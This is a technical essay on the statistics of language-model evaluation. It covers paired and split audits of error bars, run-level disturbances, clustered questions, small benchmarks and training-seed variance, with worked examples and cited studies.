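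As a control, the team also ran the same command twice for Llama-3.1 8B, a small open model, at temperature 0. Of the questions on which the runs disagreed, 163 favoured the first run and 168 the second (p = 0.63), and all but three came from a single mathematics benchmark. Three further controls used different serving software, one processor instead of eight, or an older type of processor. In these, between 2.4% and 2.8% of verdicts changed, but the test detected no loss in any of the three. Four comparisons are far too few to estimate a 5% rate, so the controls mainly guard against a gross error.

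The direction of the changes matters more than their number, as two compressed versions show. One changed 8.7% of verdicts, 1,095 for the worse and 1,106 for the better, and scored practically the same as the original. The other changed 9.0%, 1,241 for the worse and 1,042 for the better, and scored 0.79 points lower, with a p-value of about 0.00002. A rule that flagged any model with more than 5% changed verdicts would have flagged both.

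The paper's headline claim, that the method can "confidently" detect a loss of 0.3 points, seems too strong. The loss was 0.29 points in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, where 453 verdicts got worse and 395 got better. The one-sided p-value was 0.025, so a two-sided p-value would have been almost exactly 0.05. The paper also combines results across benchmarks in three ways and flags a model if any of them gives a p-value below 0.05, which can raise the overall false positive rate to as much as 15%. One of the three didn't flag this model. The method still has a large advantage over an unpaired test, which would have given a two-sided p-value of about 0.56 for the same loss.

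Running questions on which the two models agree costs money but adds nothing to the test. The Amazon team ran the original model on one large benchmark ten times at a temperature of 0.3 and dropped the questions whose verdict never changed. This removed almost half the benchmark but kept 86% to 89% of the questions on which the compressed models differed from the original.

### What happens when a whole run shifts

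The coin-toss argument requires each discordant question to fall independently of the others, and a run-level disturbance breaks that requirement.

Suppose each run's expected score in the 500-question example shifts by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The standard deviation of the gap then rises from 1.83 points to $\sqrt{1.83^2 + 2 \times 1.5^2} \approx 2.80$ points. The paired test still uses about 1.83, so its false positive rate rises to 20%. The unpaired test uses 2.90, so its false positive rate is about 4%.

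An auditor who tried only the unpaired test would conclude that its error bars were about right. But those bars include question noise, which has no effect on this gap, and leave out the disturbance, which has a large one. The two errors happen to be about the same size. With a smaller or larger disturbance, the apparent calibration disappears:

| Standard deviation of the disturbance, per run | Paired test | Unpaired test |
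|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 points | 7% | 0.4% |
| 1 point | 12% | 1.4% |
| 1.5 points | 20% | 4% |
| 3 points | 44% | 22% |

Adding questions makes this worse, because it shrinks the standard errors but not the disturbance. With 5,000 questions and the same 1.5-point disturbance, the rates would be about 60% for the paired test and 41% for the unpaired one.

To avoid being misled, the auditor can apply both tests and calculate the expected unpaired rate from $\rho$ beforehand. If $\rho$ is 0.6, the unpaired test should find a difference in 0.2% of comparisons, so a rate of 4% is about twenty times too high.

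Another check compares two estimates of the spread between runs. The first is the standard deviation of the runs' overall scores. The second adds up the variation on each question, as in the formula for the gap. Wang shows that the second is far more precise, with a variance about 500 times smaller for 100 questions and five runs. But it assumes that the questions vary independently, so it misses any disturbance that moves answers together. If the overall scores clearly vary more than the second estimate predicts, there is such a disturbance.

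Even without question-level data, the standard deviation of a run's score has an upper limit. Because question noise can't be negative, that limit is $\sqrt{\bar p(1-\bar p)/N}$ unless answers move together. One setting that Bjarnason and colleagues tested comes suspiciously close. Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 solved 22.3% of the 500 tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points against a limit of 1.86. Without a disturbance, the model would need nearly the same 22% chance of solving every task to get that close, which isn't believable for real software bugs. With only ten runs, though, the high standard deviation may well be luck.

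The random seed can also link questions within a run. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, examined twelve sets of runs by small models, each set containing 30 to 100 passes through a benchmark. Questions tended to go right or wrong together when all the questions in a pass shared one seed, but showed no detectable tendency to do so when every answer had its own seed. The same random numbers that favoured the letter B on one multiple-choice question favoured it on others. Using the same worked examples in every prompt of a pass had a similar effect. A shared preference for B may not change the average score much, since it helps on questions whose answer is B and hurts on the rest.

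Ali's twelve clean results are encouraging, but they can't rule out a disturbance large enough to matter. Even in the most favourable set of runs, the smallest correlation between questions that the test reliably detects is about 0.025, but a disturbance of 1.5 points in the 500-question example corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.003.

### How large real disturbances are

The best evidence on time of day comes from one physics problem. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave it to a fixed version of GPT-4o ten times every three hours from August to October 2025, 6,930 times in all. They found no overall drift, but did find six cycles, which they interpret as a daily rhythm that changes over the week. Each cycle had an amplitude of about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, and by their calculation the six accounted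 for about 20% of the variance. Together they would shift the score of a run started at a random time by about 2.6 points (one standard deviation), which is more than the example assumes.

That figure is probably too high for a benchmark. The average of ten answers to this problem varies by about 8 points by chance, and the researchers selected the cycles because they stood out from that noise, which tends to exaggerate their size. Other questions may also respond differently, in which case the shifts would partly cancel over 500 questions. The researchers suggest that providers may use cheaper methods when demand is high, but they had no access to the servers. *Agents of Discovery* (2025), a study of AI agents that analyse physics data, reports a smaller test that ran GPT-4.1 over five days, including a weekend. Responses were faster at the weekend, but average performance was fairly stable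 among the runs that succeeded.

A coding agent's score also depends on the computer it works on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes tests of a Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six limits on memory and processing power. The success rate was 6 points higher with no limits than with the benchmark's recommended resources strictly enforced. Allowing three times the recommended resources cut infrastructure errors from 5.8% of tasks to 2.1%, but success barely changed, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Removing the limits entirely raised success by almost 4 more points while errors fell by only 1.6, so the extra resources were making some tasks easier. On SWE-bench, five times the memory added 1.54 points.

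These effects come from deliberate settings, and they distort a comparison only when the two arms, or the two models in a published comparison, ran under different limits. If both arms of an audit use the same limits, the effects cancel and can't be detected. Anthropic also reports anecdotally, without measurements, that pass rates vary with the time of day, and advises treating leads below 3 points with scepticism unless the setups match.

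Benchmark designers can reduce some of this noise. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to reset the time, memory and processing power for its tasks, and it now allows eight hours for each. The leading models rarely or never run out of time, and the new version has fewer errors than the previous one.

### Mixing the arms in one queue

Bellibatlu and colleagues advise mixing, or interleaving, the arms, which an auditor can do by placing all the requests in one queue. For each question, the harness sends both arms' requests close together in random order. If the order were fixed, the arm that always went second might benefit from something the server had stored while handling the first request.

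If interleaving works perfectly, the shift cancels in the gap and the rates in the example return to 5% for the paired test and 0.2% for the unpaired one. If the paired test fails 20% of the time when the arms run on separate days but only 5% when they share a queue, the extra failures probably come from something that changed between the days. The 20% is the relevant figure for a published comparison whose models ran on separate days.

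Interleaving can't remove a difference that stays with one arm, such as a lower memory limit or a separate copy of the server. It is also less reliable for long agent tasks, since two attempts that start together may finish hours apart.

A good result when a model is compared with itself doesn't guarantee a fair comparison between two different models, because the same conditions can affect them differently. Anthropic gives the example of a task that involves fitting a statistical network. Some models start by installing a large collection of Python packages, and under a tight memory limit they crash before writing any code. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and aren't affected. The limit would affect two arms of the same model equally, so the audit wouldn't reveal the problem.

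### Error bars that pass but are too narrow

Error bars based only on the spread between repeated runs, like Terminal-Bench's, leave out question noise. In the 500-question example, a run's score has a standard deviation of $1.83/\sqrt{2} \approx 1.30$ points. This gives a 95% interval of about ±2.5 points for one run, compared with ±4.0 with question noise included.

These narrower bars pass the audit because they measure answer noise, which is the only source of difference between two runs on the same questions. If the repeated runs took place on different days, the bars will also include the kind of disturbance that makes the paired test fail. The audit can catch a smaller mistake, which is using the 1.96 cut-off with very few runs. The estimated standard deviation is then so uncertain that the false positive rate would be 19% with two runs per arm and 8.6% with five. The correct cut-off,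 from Student's t-distribution, brings both back to 5%.

Leaving out question noise matters when the models really are different. Suppose two models have the same average over all questions of this kind (the equal-average null) but different strengths. On any particular 500 questions, one will have a small advantage because of which questions were selected. Suppose also that the correlation between their answers is 0.45, similar to the lowest Kotawala found between neighbouring models at the top of one leaderboard, and that each has a between-run correlation of 0.6, as before. With one run per model and rerun-only bars, we would declare a difference between these equally good models 9.5% of the time.

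More runs make this much worse. Averaging ten runs per model shrinks the answer noise and the error bars, but not the advantage from the selection of questions. The rule would then produce a false difference about 37% of the time, while comparing a model with itself, using ten runs per arm, would still give a reassuring 5%.

Terminal-Bench has so few tasks that the omission is large. An agent that scores 84.7% with a $\rho$ of 0.6 would need an interval of at least 5 points either side to account for the choice of tasks, however many times it ran. The published interval is 2.1 points. Rerunning the same tasks would not reveal this gap or clusters of related tasks, so an audit of either has to give the two arms different questions.

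## Giving each arm different questions

New questions of the same kind are rarely available, so the practical way to include question noise in the comparison is to split the benchmark at random and give each arm one half. If one half happens to be harder, the two scores differ, much as they would if each arm were given new questions.

### How a split audit works

1. Shuffle the questions. Give the first half to one arm and the rest to the other.
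2. Run the model on each half with the same settings, or take the answers from a saved run of the whole benchmark.
3. Recalculate the error bars from each arm's own half with the report's formula, and apply its rule for declaring a difference. The rule has to be unpaired, because no question appears in both arms.
4. Shuffle again and repeat.

In the 500-question example, each arm now has 250 questions. The simple formula gives a standard error of 2.90 points for each arm and 4.10 points for the difference between them, so the difference has to exceed 8.0 points to be statistically significant.

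The simple formula should pass this audit on almost any benchmark. Suppose the marks are already fixed and only the shuffle is random. If $S^2$ is the variance of all the marks and the arms receive $n_1$ and $n_2$ questions, then across all possible shuffles

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{gap}) = S^2\left(\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_2}\right)$$

The unpaired test uses the same expression, with $S^2$ estimated within each arm. Its false positive rate is therefore about 5% whatever produced the marks, unless the arms are very small. Error bars that differ much from those given by the simple formula will fail.

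The error bars based only on reruns, which passed when both arms shared questions, fail here. With one run per arm and a between-run correlation of 0.6, they account for only 40% of the variance in the gap between two halves, so the false positive rate is 22%. Averaging ten runs per arm raises the rate to 62%, because the error bars shrink much more than the real variation does.

Error bars that reflect only the variation between runs are still common. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) reports 95% intervals from three runs with different seeds on AIME 2025, a school mathematics competition with 30 questions. One method scored 32.3%, with an interval from 30.5% to 34.1%. If the correlation between runs were 0.6, the interval would need to extend about 13 points either side of the score to cover the uncertainty from the choice of questions alone.

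Splitting real results can also expose problems that simulations miss. *Measured or Real?* (2026) tested two rules for deciding which of two models is better, using results from two evaluation protocols. In simulations with six equal models, both rules had close to a 5% chance of naming any false winner. But when the paper compared models with themselves on split real data, the rule that pooled the protocols named a false winner 18.7% of the time, compared with 3.6% for the rule that tested each protocol separately.

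Halving the benchmark widens the error bars, which makes a run-level disturbance harder to detect. The 1.5-point disturbance that raised the paired test's false positive rate to 20% raises this test's rate only to about 8%. If the auditor splits a saved run, a disturbance that affects all its answers equally cancels out completely.

An auditor can easily reshuffle the answers from a saved run thousands of times, but each shuffle isn't a new experiment, because an arm in one shuffle shares about half its questions with the same arm in the next. Together, the shuffles measure the false positive rate precisely for this one set of marks, but not how much the rate would vary with another set. In the extreme case of the faulty Microsoft metric, the same user distorted all 200 splits.

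### Ten answers to one question

Many reports use several answers to each question, which reduces answer noise. Some then calculate the error bar as if every answer came from a different question. Ten answers to each of 250 questions would count as 2,500 questions, and the formula would give a standard error of 1.30 points for the gap.

That figure is too small, because ten answers to a hard question tend to be wrong together. With $K$ answers per question, the variance is larger than the formula assumes by a factor of

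$$1 + (K-1)\rho = 1 + (10-1) \times 0.6 = 6.4$$

The gap's true standard deviation is $\sqrt{6.4} \approx 2.53$ times the published figure, or 3.28 points. The split audit gives a false positive rate of

$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{-1.96}{\sqrt{6.4}}\right) \approx 44\%$$

If both arms answer the same questions instead, question difficulty cancels out and the same error bar gives a false positive rate of 0.2%. The bars are two and a half times too narrow for a claim about new questions, but an auditor who ran only this version could conclude that they were too wide.

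A correlation of 0.6 is realistic. On FRAMES, a test of finding and combining facts from several documents, Mustahsan and colleagues measured correlations from 0.50 to 0.71 between runs of the same model. If a split audit counted ten answers to each question as independent, correlations in that range would give false positive rates of 40% to 47%.

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found that pooling repeated runs can make intervals too narrow or too wide, using 99 programming problems with five runs each. The median between-run correlation was 0.744. For a claim about new problems, the correct interval was about 2.05 times as wide as the one from pooling all 495 results. For a claim about those 99 problems only, the pooled interval was 1.96 times as wide as it should have been. Those ratios imply false positive rates of about 34% when the arms get different questions and 0.01% when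 they get the same ones. With intervals that allowed for the repeated runs, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on the leaderboard were too close to separate, including all of the top three.

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) warns against pooling the answers this way. He recommends averaging the answers to each question first, then calculating the standard error from those averages. In the example, this brings the split audit back to 5%.

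It also shows that ten answers per question reduce the standard error by only 20%, whereas the pooled formula implies 68%. Even an unlimited number of answers would reduce it by only 23%, because question noise remains. Ten answers to one question give as much precision as $10/6.4 \approx 1.6$ answers to different questions, and unlimited answers give as much as $1/\rho$, or about 1.7.

*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found something similar for language models that rate answers. On the VerifyBench data set, ten ratings of an item by one model were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

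Lowering the temperature doesn't solve the problem either. In an example from Miller, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right on each one is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%. At temperature 0 it gives the likelier answer every time, so it gets each question either always right or always wrong. This removes the answer noise but triples the variance of the question noise, from 1/12 to 1/4. The correlation between runs is then 1, so ten answers to the same question are identical. Counting them as independent would give a false positive rate of about 54% in a split audit.

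### Questions that come in groups

Ten answers to one question form a cluster, and so do several questions about one passage. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) credits the variance factor to Kish's 1965 book on survey sampling, where people from one household or district tend to give similar answers. For a benchmark with clustered questions, $K$ becomes the number of questions per cluster and $\rho$ the correlation between marks within a cluster. If the clusters differ in size, their average size is a reasonable approximation for $K$.

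Suppose the 500 questions come from 100 passages with five questions each, and marks on the same passage have a correlation of 0.3. The variance factor is $1 + 4 \times 0.3 = 2.2$, so a claim about new passages needs error bars 1.48 times as wide as the simple formula gives.

Splitting the benchmark question by question won't reveal this, because most passages will have questions in both arms, so a hard passage lowers both scores. The shuffle formula still holds, and the false positive rate stays at about 5%.

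The auditor has to shuffle whole passages and give 50 to each arm. The gap between the arms' scores then has a standard deviation of 6.08 points, but the simple formula still gives 4.10, so the false positive rate is 18.6%.

Correlated marks alone don't determine whether the auditor should split by question or by group. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites work by Alberto Abadie and colleagues showing that the need to adjust for clusters depends on how researchers sampled the data and assigned the treatments. If a benchmark's makers chose passages and then wrote several questions about each, another benchmark made the same way would have different passages, so the auditor should split by passage. If they drew questions one at a time from a large pool covering 14 school subjects, another draw would cover the same subjects, and splitting by subject would overstate the uncertainty.

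Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error. Write $s_{i,c}$ for the mark on question $i$ in cluster $c$, $\bar s$ for the average mark and $n$ for the number of questions:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i}(s_{i,c}-\bar s)\Big)^2}$$

The clustered formula adds up the deviations from the average within each cluster before squaring them, whereas the simple formula squares each deviation separately. If a model averages 70% and gets all five questions about a passage right, each mark is 0.3 above average. Those five marks add $5 \times 0.3^2 = 0.45$ to the sum of squares in the simple formula, but $(5 \times 0.3)^2 = 2.25$ in the clustered one. A passage with mixed results adds much less to the clustered sum, because its positive and negative deviations offset each other.

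Miller calculated both standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage, and MGSM has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. The last column gives the false positive rate that his ratios imply if an auditor splits the questions by cluster and uses the simple formula.

| Benchmark | Average questions per cluster | Simple standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio | Implied false positive rate |
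|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 16 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | 52% |
| MGSM | 10 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | 30% |
| RACE-H | 3 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | 7.5% |

On this evidence, Miller thinks the Llama 3 report's intervals for reading comprehension are probably too narrow. The same problem affects estimates of question noise. Wang didn't adjust for clusters, so his finding that answer noise usually exceeds question noise may not hold where questions come in large groups.

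Clustering can be much stronger than in Miller's examples. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, builds about 45 questions from each of its rules. Across 30 models, the average correlation within a rule was 0.90. Thousands of questions gave only as much information as about 130 independent ones, and accounting for the clustering widened an interval from ±1.2 points to ±7.5.

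Software can fail to detect clusters even when the analyst uses a model that should measure them. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated benchmarks with 250 clusters and found that clustered standard errors were about 1.4 to 2.1 times the simple ones. In an early version, he used a mixed model, which estimates the variance between clusters directly. The software estimated that variance as zero, which implies no clustering, although he had built clusters into the data. Splitting by cluster could reveal such a failure.

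### When there are few clusters, or no labels

The clustered formula estimates the variation between clusters from the clusters themselves, so it needs a reasonable number of them. *GYROval* cites about 50 as the usual minimum. It gives false positive rates of 8% to 12% for tests at a nominal 5% with 11 to 20 clusters.

Another remedy is a bootstrap that redraws whole clusters, available in the Python library *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026). It also becomes less reliable when there are few clusters. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) tested it on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems generated from templates. As the questions came from fewer templates, the simple interval's coverage (the share of intervals that contain the true value) fell from 99% to 54%. The cluster bootstrap did better, with 97% coverage for 50 templates, 93% for 20 and 85% for 10. On SWE-bench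 Verified, with tasks grouped by code repository, its coverage fell from 91% with eight repositories to zero with one, because a single repository provides no information about how repositories differ.

Having few clusters also limits the audit. There are only 126 ways to divide ten equal clusters into two groups of five, so thousands of shuffles would mostly repeat earlier ones. For a benchmark with so few clusters, the paper recommends estimating the correlation within clusters from earlier results on a wider range of sources, then multiplying the interval's width by the square root of the variance factor.

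Some benchmarks have no labelled clusters. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) converted the questions in several popular benchmarks into numerical representations of their meaning and measured how tightly they grouped together. On a scale where 0.5 means random scatter and 1 means tight groups, every benchmark scored above 0.6. But similar questions don't necessarily produce correlated marks. An auditor could check by grouping the most similar questions, splitting by those groups, and comparing the false positive rate with that of a question-by-question split.

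### Very small benchmarks

Even with independent questions and the right formula, a 95% interval can be unreliable if the benchmark is small. The usual interval relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results approximately follow a normal distribution. The approximation can be poor with 30 questions or a score near 0 or 100%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this with simulated benchmarks of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 100%, generated 200 sets of results for each accuracy and size, and counted how often each type of interval contained the true value. With 100 questions, the normal 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. The same calculation for 30 questions gives about 87%. Bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95% on small benchmarks, but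 two alternatives stayed close to it.

One is the Wilson interval. For a score $\hat p$ on $N$ questions, with $z = 1.96$, it is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2N}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{N}} \;\pm\; \frac{z}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{N}}\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{N} + \frac{z^2}{4N^2}}$$

This moves the centre of the interval towards 50% and keeps both ends between 0 and 100%. The other is a Bayesian interval, which assumes that every accuracy is equally likely before the test. After $k$ correct answers, the interval is the middle 95% of a beta distribution with parameters $1+k$ and $1+N-k$.

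On a 30-question mathematics test, the choice between normal and Wilson intervals matters little for a middling score. A model that gets 21 right has a normal interval of 54% to 86% and a Wilson interval of 52% to 83%. But if it gets all 30 right, the normal interval has zero width, as if the model could never make a mistake, while the Wilson interval runs from 89% to 100%. For a model whose true accuracy is 90%, the normal interval contains that value only 81% of the time, compared with 97% for Wilson. Bowyer and colleagues found zero-width intervals for real models on AIME 2025 II, which has 15 questions.

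Accurate error bars are even harder to get on small benchmarks when the questions are clustered. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations, Miller's clustered interval also had too little coverage on small samples, and only a Bayesian model that included the clusters reached the right coverage at every size. The test partly favored the Bayesian method, because the simulated data came from the same model that the method assumed. But the method still did well when Bowyer and colleagues changed the true accuracies so that they no longer matched its assumptions.

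Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, agrees with Bowyer and colleagues about Wilson intervals for one right-or-wrong score and advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 questions. But he disagrees about how to compare two models on the same questions. In his simulations, an older adjustment by Bonett and Price had better worst-case coverage and fewer false positives than their Bayesian method, and ran much faster.

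Same-model comparisons are poor at finding these faults. Suppose an auditor splits a 30-question test into two arms of 15, the smallest sample for which Arawjo's software reports any statistics. With the normal approximation, the false positive rate is about 6.7% for a model with a true accuracy of 70% and only 2.5% for one at 90%, even though the individual intervals are least reliable when accuracy is near 100%. The intervals tend to be wrong in the same direction in both arms, so much of the error cancels in the difference between the two scores. At 90%, the model also answers every question in both arms correctly in about 4% of splits, which leaves the test statistic undefined.

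Bowyer and colleagues saw the same pattern when both models answered the same questions. The normal and Bayesian intervals had similar coverage when the models were equally accurate, but the Bayesian ones did better as the true difference in accuracy grew. Simulating models of known and differing accuracy is therefore a better way to check intervals on a very small benchmark.

Small benchmarks also make published measures of noise hard to interpret. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine models 20 times each on several mathematics tests, including the 30-question AIME 2024, and reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between seeds. With 30 independent questions, the standard deviation can't exceed $\sqrt{0.25/30}$, or 9.1 points. The figures above that limit may be the gap between the best and worst runs, or something may have made many answers right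 or wrong together.

### Which faults each design reveals

The table compares five kinds of error bar on the 500-question example, with the questions grouped into the 100 passages described above and no run-level disturbance. The percentages are the false positive rates an auditor should expect, and the last column gives each error bar's fault when it is used for a claim about new passages. Averaging ten answers makes the passage problem slightly worse, because the bars shrink but the differences between passages remain.

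| Error bar | Same questions in both arms | Split question by question | Split by whole passage | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread between reruns, one run per arm | 5% | 22% | 40% | Leaves out question noise |
| Ten answers per question, all counted as independent | 0.2% | 44% | 65% | Counts repeated answers as new questions and ignores passages |
| Ten answers averaged for each question | Under 0.001% | 5% | 25% | Ignores passages |
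| Simple formula, one answer per question | 0.2% | 5% | 19% | Ignores passages |
| Clustered standard error, one answer per question | Under 0.001% | 1% | 5% | None |

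## Comparing training methods: when the seed changes the model

All the designs so far compare fixed weights, so none of them can test a claim about the training that produced those weights. "This model scores higher" is a claim about one set of numbers. "This training method is better" is a claim about every model the method could produce, and most methods produce a different model each time. Training draws random numbers to set the starting values of new weights and to shuffle the examples, so a new training seed gives new weights. (Sampling seeds and harness seeds leave the weights alone.)

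To test an error bar used to compare training methods, the auditor has to train two models with the same method but different seeds, then compare them. The two models may really differ in ability. If they do, a rule that detects the difference is correct about those models, but it would be wrong to conclude that one method is better, because both were trained with the same method.

### One network design, trained 100,000 times

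The clearest audit of this kind predates today's language models. In *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, Reimers and Gurevych (2018) took one neural network design that labels words in sentences, for example as names or mentions of events. They trained it 100,000 times on each of seven tasks, changing only the random seed. They assigned half the models to "approach A" and half to a second, identical approach. They then compared models from the two groups on the same test sentences, using a bootstrap test at the 5% level.

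Researchers often train a model many times, keep the one that does best on a separate development set, and report only that model's test score. This procedure looks fairer, so Reimers and Gurevych also tested it. They let each side pick the best of 50 models and repeated the comparison 1,000 times. The last column shows the results when they instead compared the averages of 25 models per side.

| Task | One model per side | Best of 50 per side | Average of 25 per side |
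|---|---|---|---|
| Entities (ACE 2005) | 29.0% | 24.9% | 4.7% |
| Events (ACE 2005) | 34.5% | 29.1% | 4.7% |
| Phrases (CoNLL 2000) | 18.4% | 15.8% | 4.6% |
| English names (CoNLL 2003) | 31.0% | 21.7% | 5.2% |
| German names (CoNLL 2003) | 33.2% | 25.7% | 4.8% |
| German names (GermEval 2014) | 26.8% | 16.7% | 4.9% |
| Events (TempEval 3) | 10.7% | 9.4% | 4.7% |

Picking the best of 50 helped only a little, because a development set is a small sample. The correlation between development and test scores ranged from about zero to 0.42. Reimers and Gurevych give an example of two models, trained with the same method, that both score 78% on the development set. One has a true accuracy of 80% and gets 81% on the test, while the other has a true accuracy of 76% and gets 75%. The method beats or loses to a rival that scores 79% depending on which model its developers happen to submit. More training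 runs don't remove the problem. On English names, the false positive rate levelled off after 40 to 50 runs per side and was still 21% with 100.

The bootstrap test was working properly. Its null hypothesis is that the two trained models being compared would do equally well on all text of this kind, and models trained from different seeds often wouldn't. On the ACE events task, the largest gap between two runs was 9 points of F1, a score that penalizes both missed and false labels. Many of the "false" positives therefore correctly detected a difference between the two models. The mistake is to take a better model as proof of a better training method.

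### How much the seed inflates the rate

Suppose a method's true score varies between training seeds with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the test's standard error for the gap between two models is SE. The test allows only for the second source of variation, but the gap contains both:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{gap}) = 2\sigma^2 + \mathrm{SE}^2$$

The factor of 2 is there because each side has its own seed. The test declares a difference when the gap exceeds $1.96\,\mathrm{SE}$, so for one method compared with itself

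$$\text{false positive rate} = 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{-1.96}{\sqrt{1 + 2\sigma^2/\mathrm{SE}^2}}\right)$$

The false-positive rate is 11% when $\sigma$ is half of SE, 26% when the two are equal, and 51% when $\sigma$ is twice SE. The arithmetic is the same as for a run-level disturbance, since a lucky seed also raises a whole arm's scores together. But interleaving the requests can't remove the seed's effect, because the seed changes the weights.

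Reimers and Gurevych's data allow a rough check of the formula. They report the gap that was just large enough to be significant, which is about two standard errors, and the gap that 95% of pairs stayed below. These imply that $\sigma$ was between about 0.55 and 1.4 times SE, depending on the task. With those values, the formula gives false positive rates of 12% to 38%, which are slightly higher than the measured rate on every task, but by no more than 4 points.

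A bigger benchmark makes the problem worse, as it does with a run-level disturbance. Quadrupling the number of questions raises a rate of 26% to 51%.

The spread of scores between seeds overstates $\sigma$ because it includes luck with the particular test questions. If the observed standard deviation between runs is $s$, then $\sigma^2 = s^2 - \mathrm{SE}^2/2$, which can be close to zero. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) found this for standard image classifiers. Their test scores varied noticeably between seeds, but a seed that scored above average on one set of test images did no better than average on a second set. For such a method, an ordinary significance test would have a false positive rate near 5%, and retraining would add little. The paper also describes two cases with large true variation, so an evaluator has to measure $\sigma$ for the method in question.

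### The warning from reinforcement learning

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards for its actions, ran into this problem at about the same time. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson and colleagues trained one algorithm ten times to control a simulated running animal called HalfCheetah, changing only the seed. They then split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' learning curves looked like those of two different algorithms, with an average t-statistic of −9.09 and a p-value of 0.0016. One split of ten runs is enough to show that such a result can happen, but not to estimate how often it does.

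In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) measured how often statistical tests find a difference between an algorithm and itself. In their opening example, "Algo1" beats "Algo2" on HalfCheetah with five seeds each (p = 0.031), although both are the same program. They then repeatedly split 42 runs of one algorithm at random into two groups. With five runs per group, a bootstrap over the runs found a difference about 10% of the time. Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal variances, found one only slightly more than 5% of the time.

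The bootstrap does badly here because five runs are too few to represent well all the runs an algorithm could produce. The 2018 paper advises against using it with fewer than 20 runs. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2019) raised that minimum to 50 after testing the bootstrap on 192 runs each of two algorithms and on several artificial distributions.

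### Seed variance in language models

Several recent papers report how much results vary between training runs when language models are improved with reinforcement learning or fine-tuning (further training on selected examples). Some found little variation. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), scores from three runs of reinforcement learning on code had standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.5 points for a model with 32 billion parameters, and about 0.7 to 1.0 for one with 7 billion. *PRISM* (2026), which trains a model to design teams of AI agents, reports standard deviations mostly below 0.6 points. Its average over all benchmarks varied by at most 0.2 points, and it led ordinary fine-tuning by 3.2 points, a large enough margin that three runs are plenty to establish it.

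Other studies found much more variation between seeds. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) had AI agents improve a 4-billion-parameter model. The standard deviations over three training seeds were mostly 1 to 3 points but reached 5.6 on mathematics and 6.9 on code. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) trained one recipe with two seeds, and the scores differed by up to 2.1 points on most benchmarks and by 4.0 on GPQA, a science test. An older fine-tuning study, *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025), reports a variance of 18.2 on its least stable language task, which is a standard deviation of 4.3 points. It found no support for some researchers' belief that seed 42 is especially good.

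Part of this variation comes from luck in how the model answers, not from training. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) repeated one reinforcement learning run three times and found a standard deviation of 5.1 points on AIME but only 0.2 on the average of its benchmarks. AIME is so small that this luck could account for all 5.1 points. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* found that evaluation seeds alone could explain many reported gains from reinforcement learning on small mathematics tests.

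In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) describe fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek. They spent weeks comparing training data and recipes before retraining one configuration with new seeds. The three runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, and this 7.7-point range was wider than any effect they had been trying to explain. The retraining invalidated five conclusions they had already written down.

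The reported sampling error of a score is ±3.4 points. If that is a 95% interval, an unpaired test would need a gap of about 4.8 points to find a significant difference, and two of the three pairs of seeds would differ significantly. The low run also suggests that the variation doesn't follow a bell curve. That run failed to give its answer in the requested form 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two, and did much worse on logic questions. A method like this may usually work and occasionally fail badly, but three runs are too few to distinguish that from ordinary variation.

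Three runs are also too few to measure a standard deviation well. The researchers estimated 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. If scores are roughly normal, the interval for every three-run figure above is just as wide relative to its estimate, so the true value behind a reported standard deviation of 0.5 points could be about 3.

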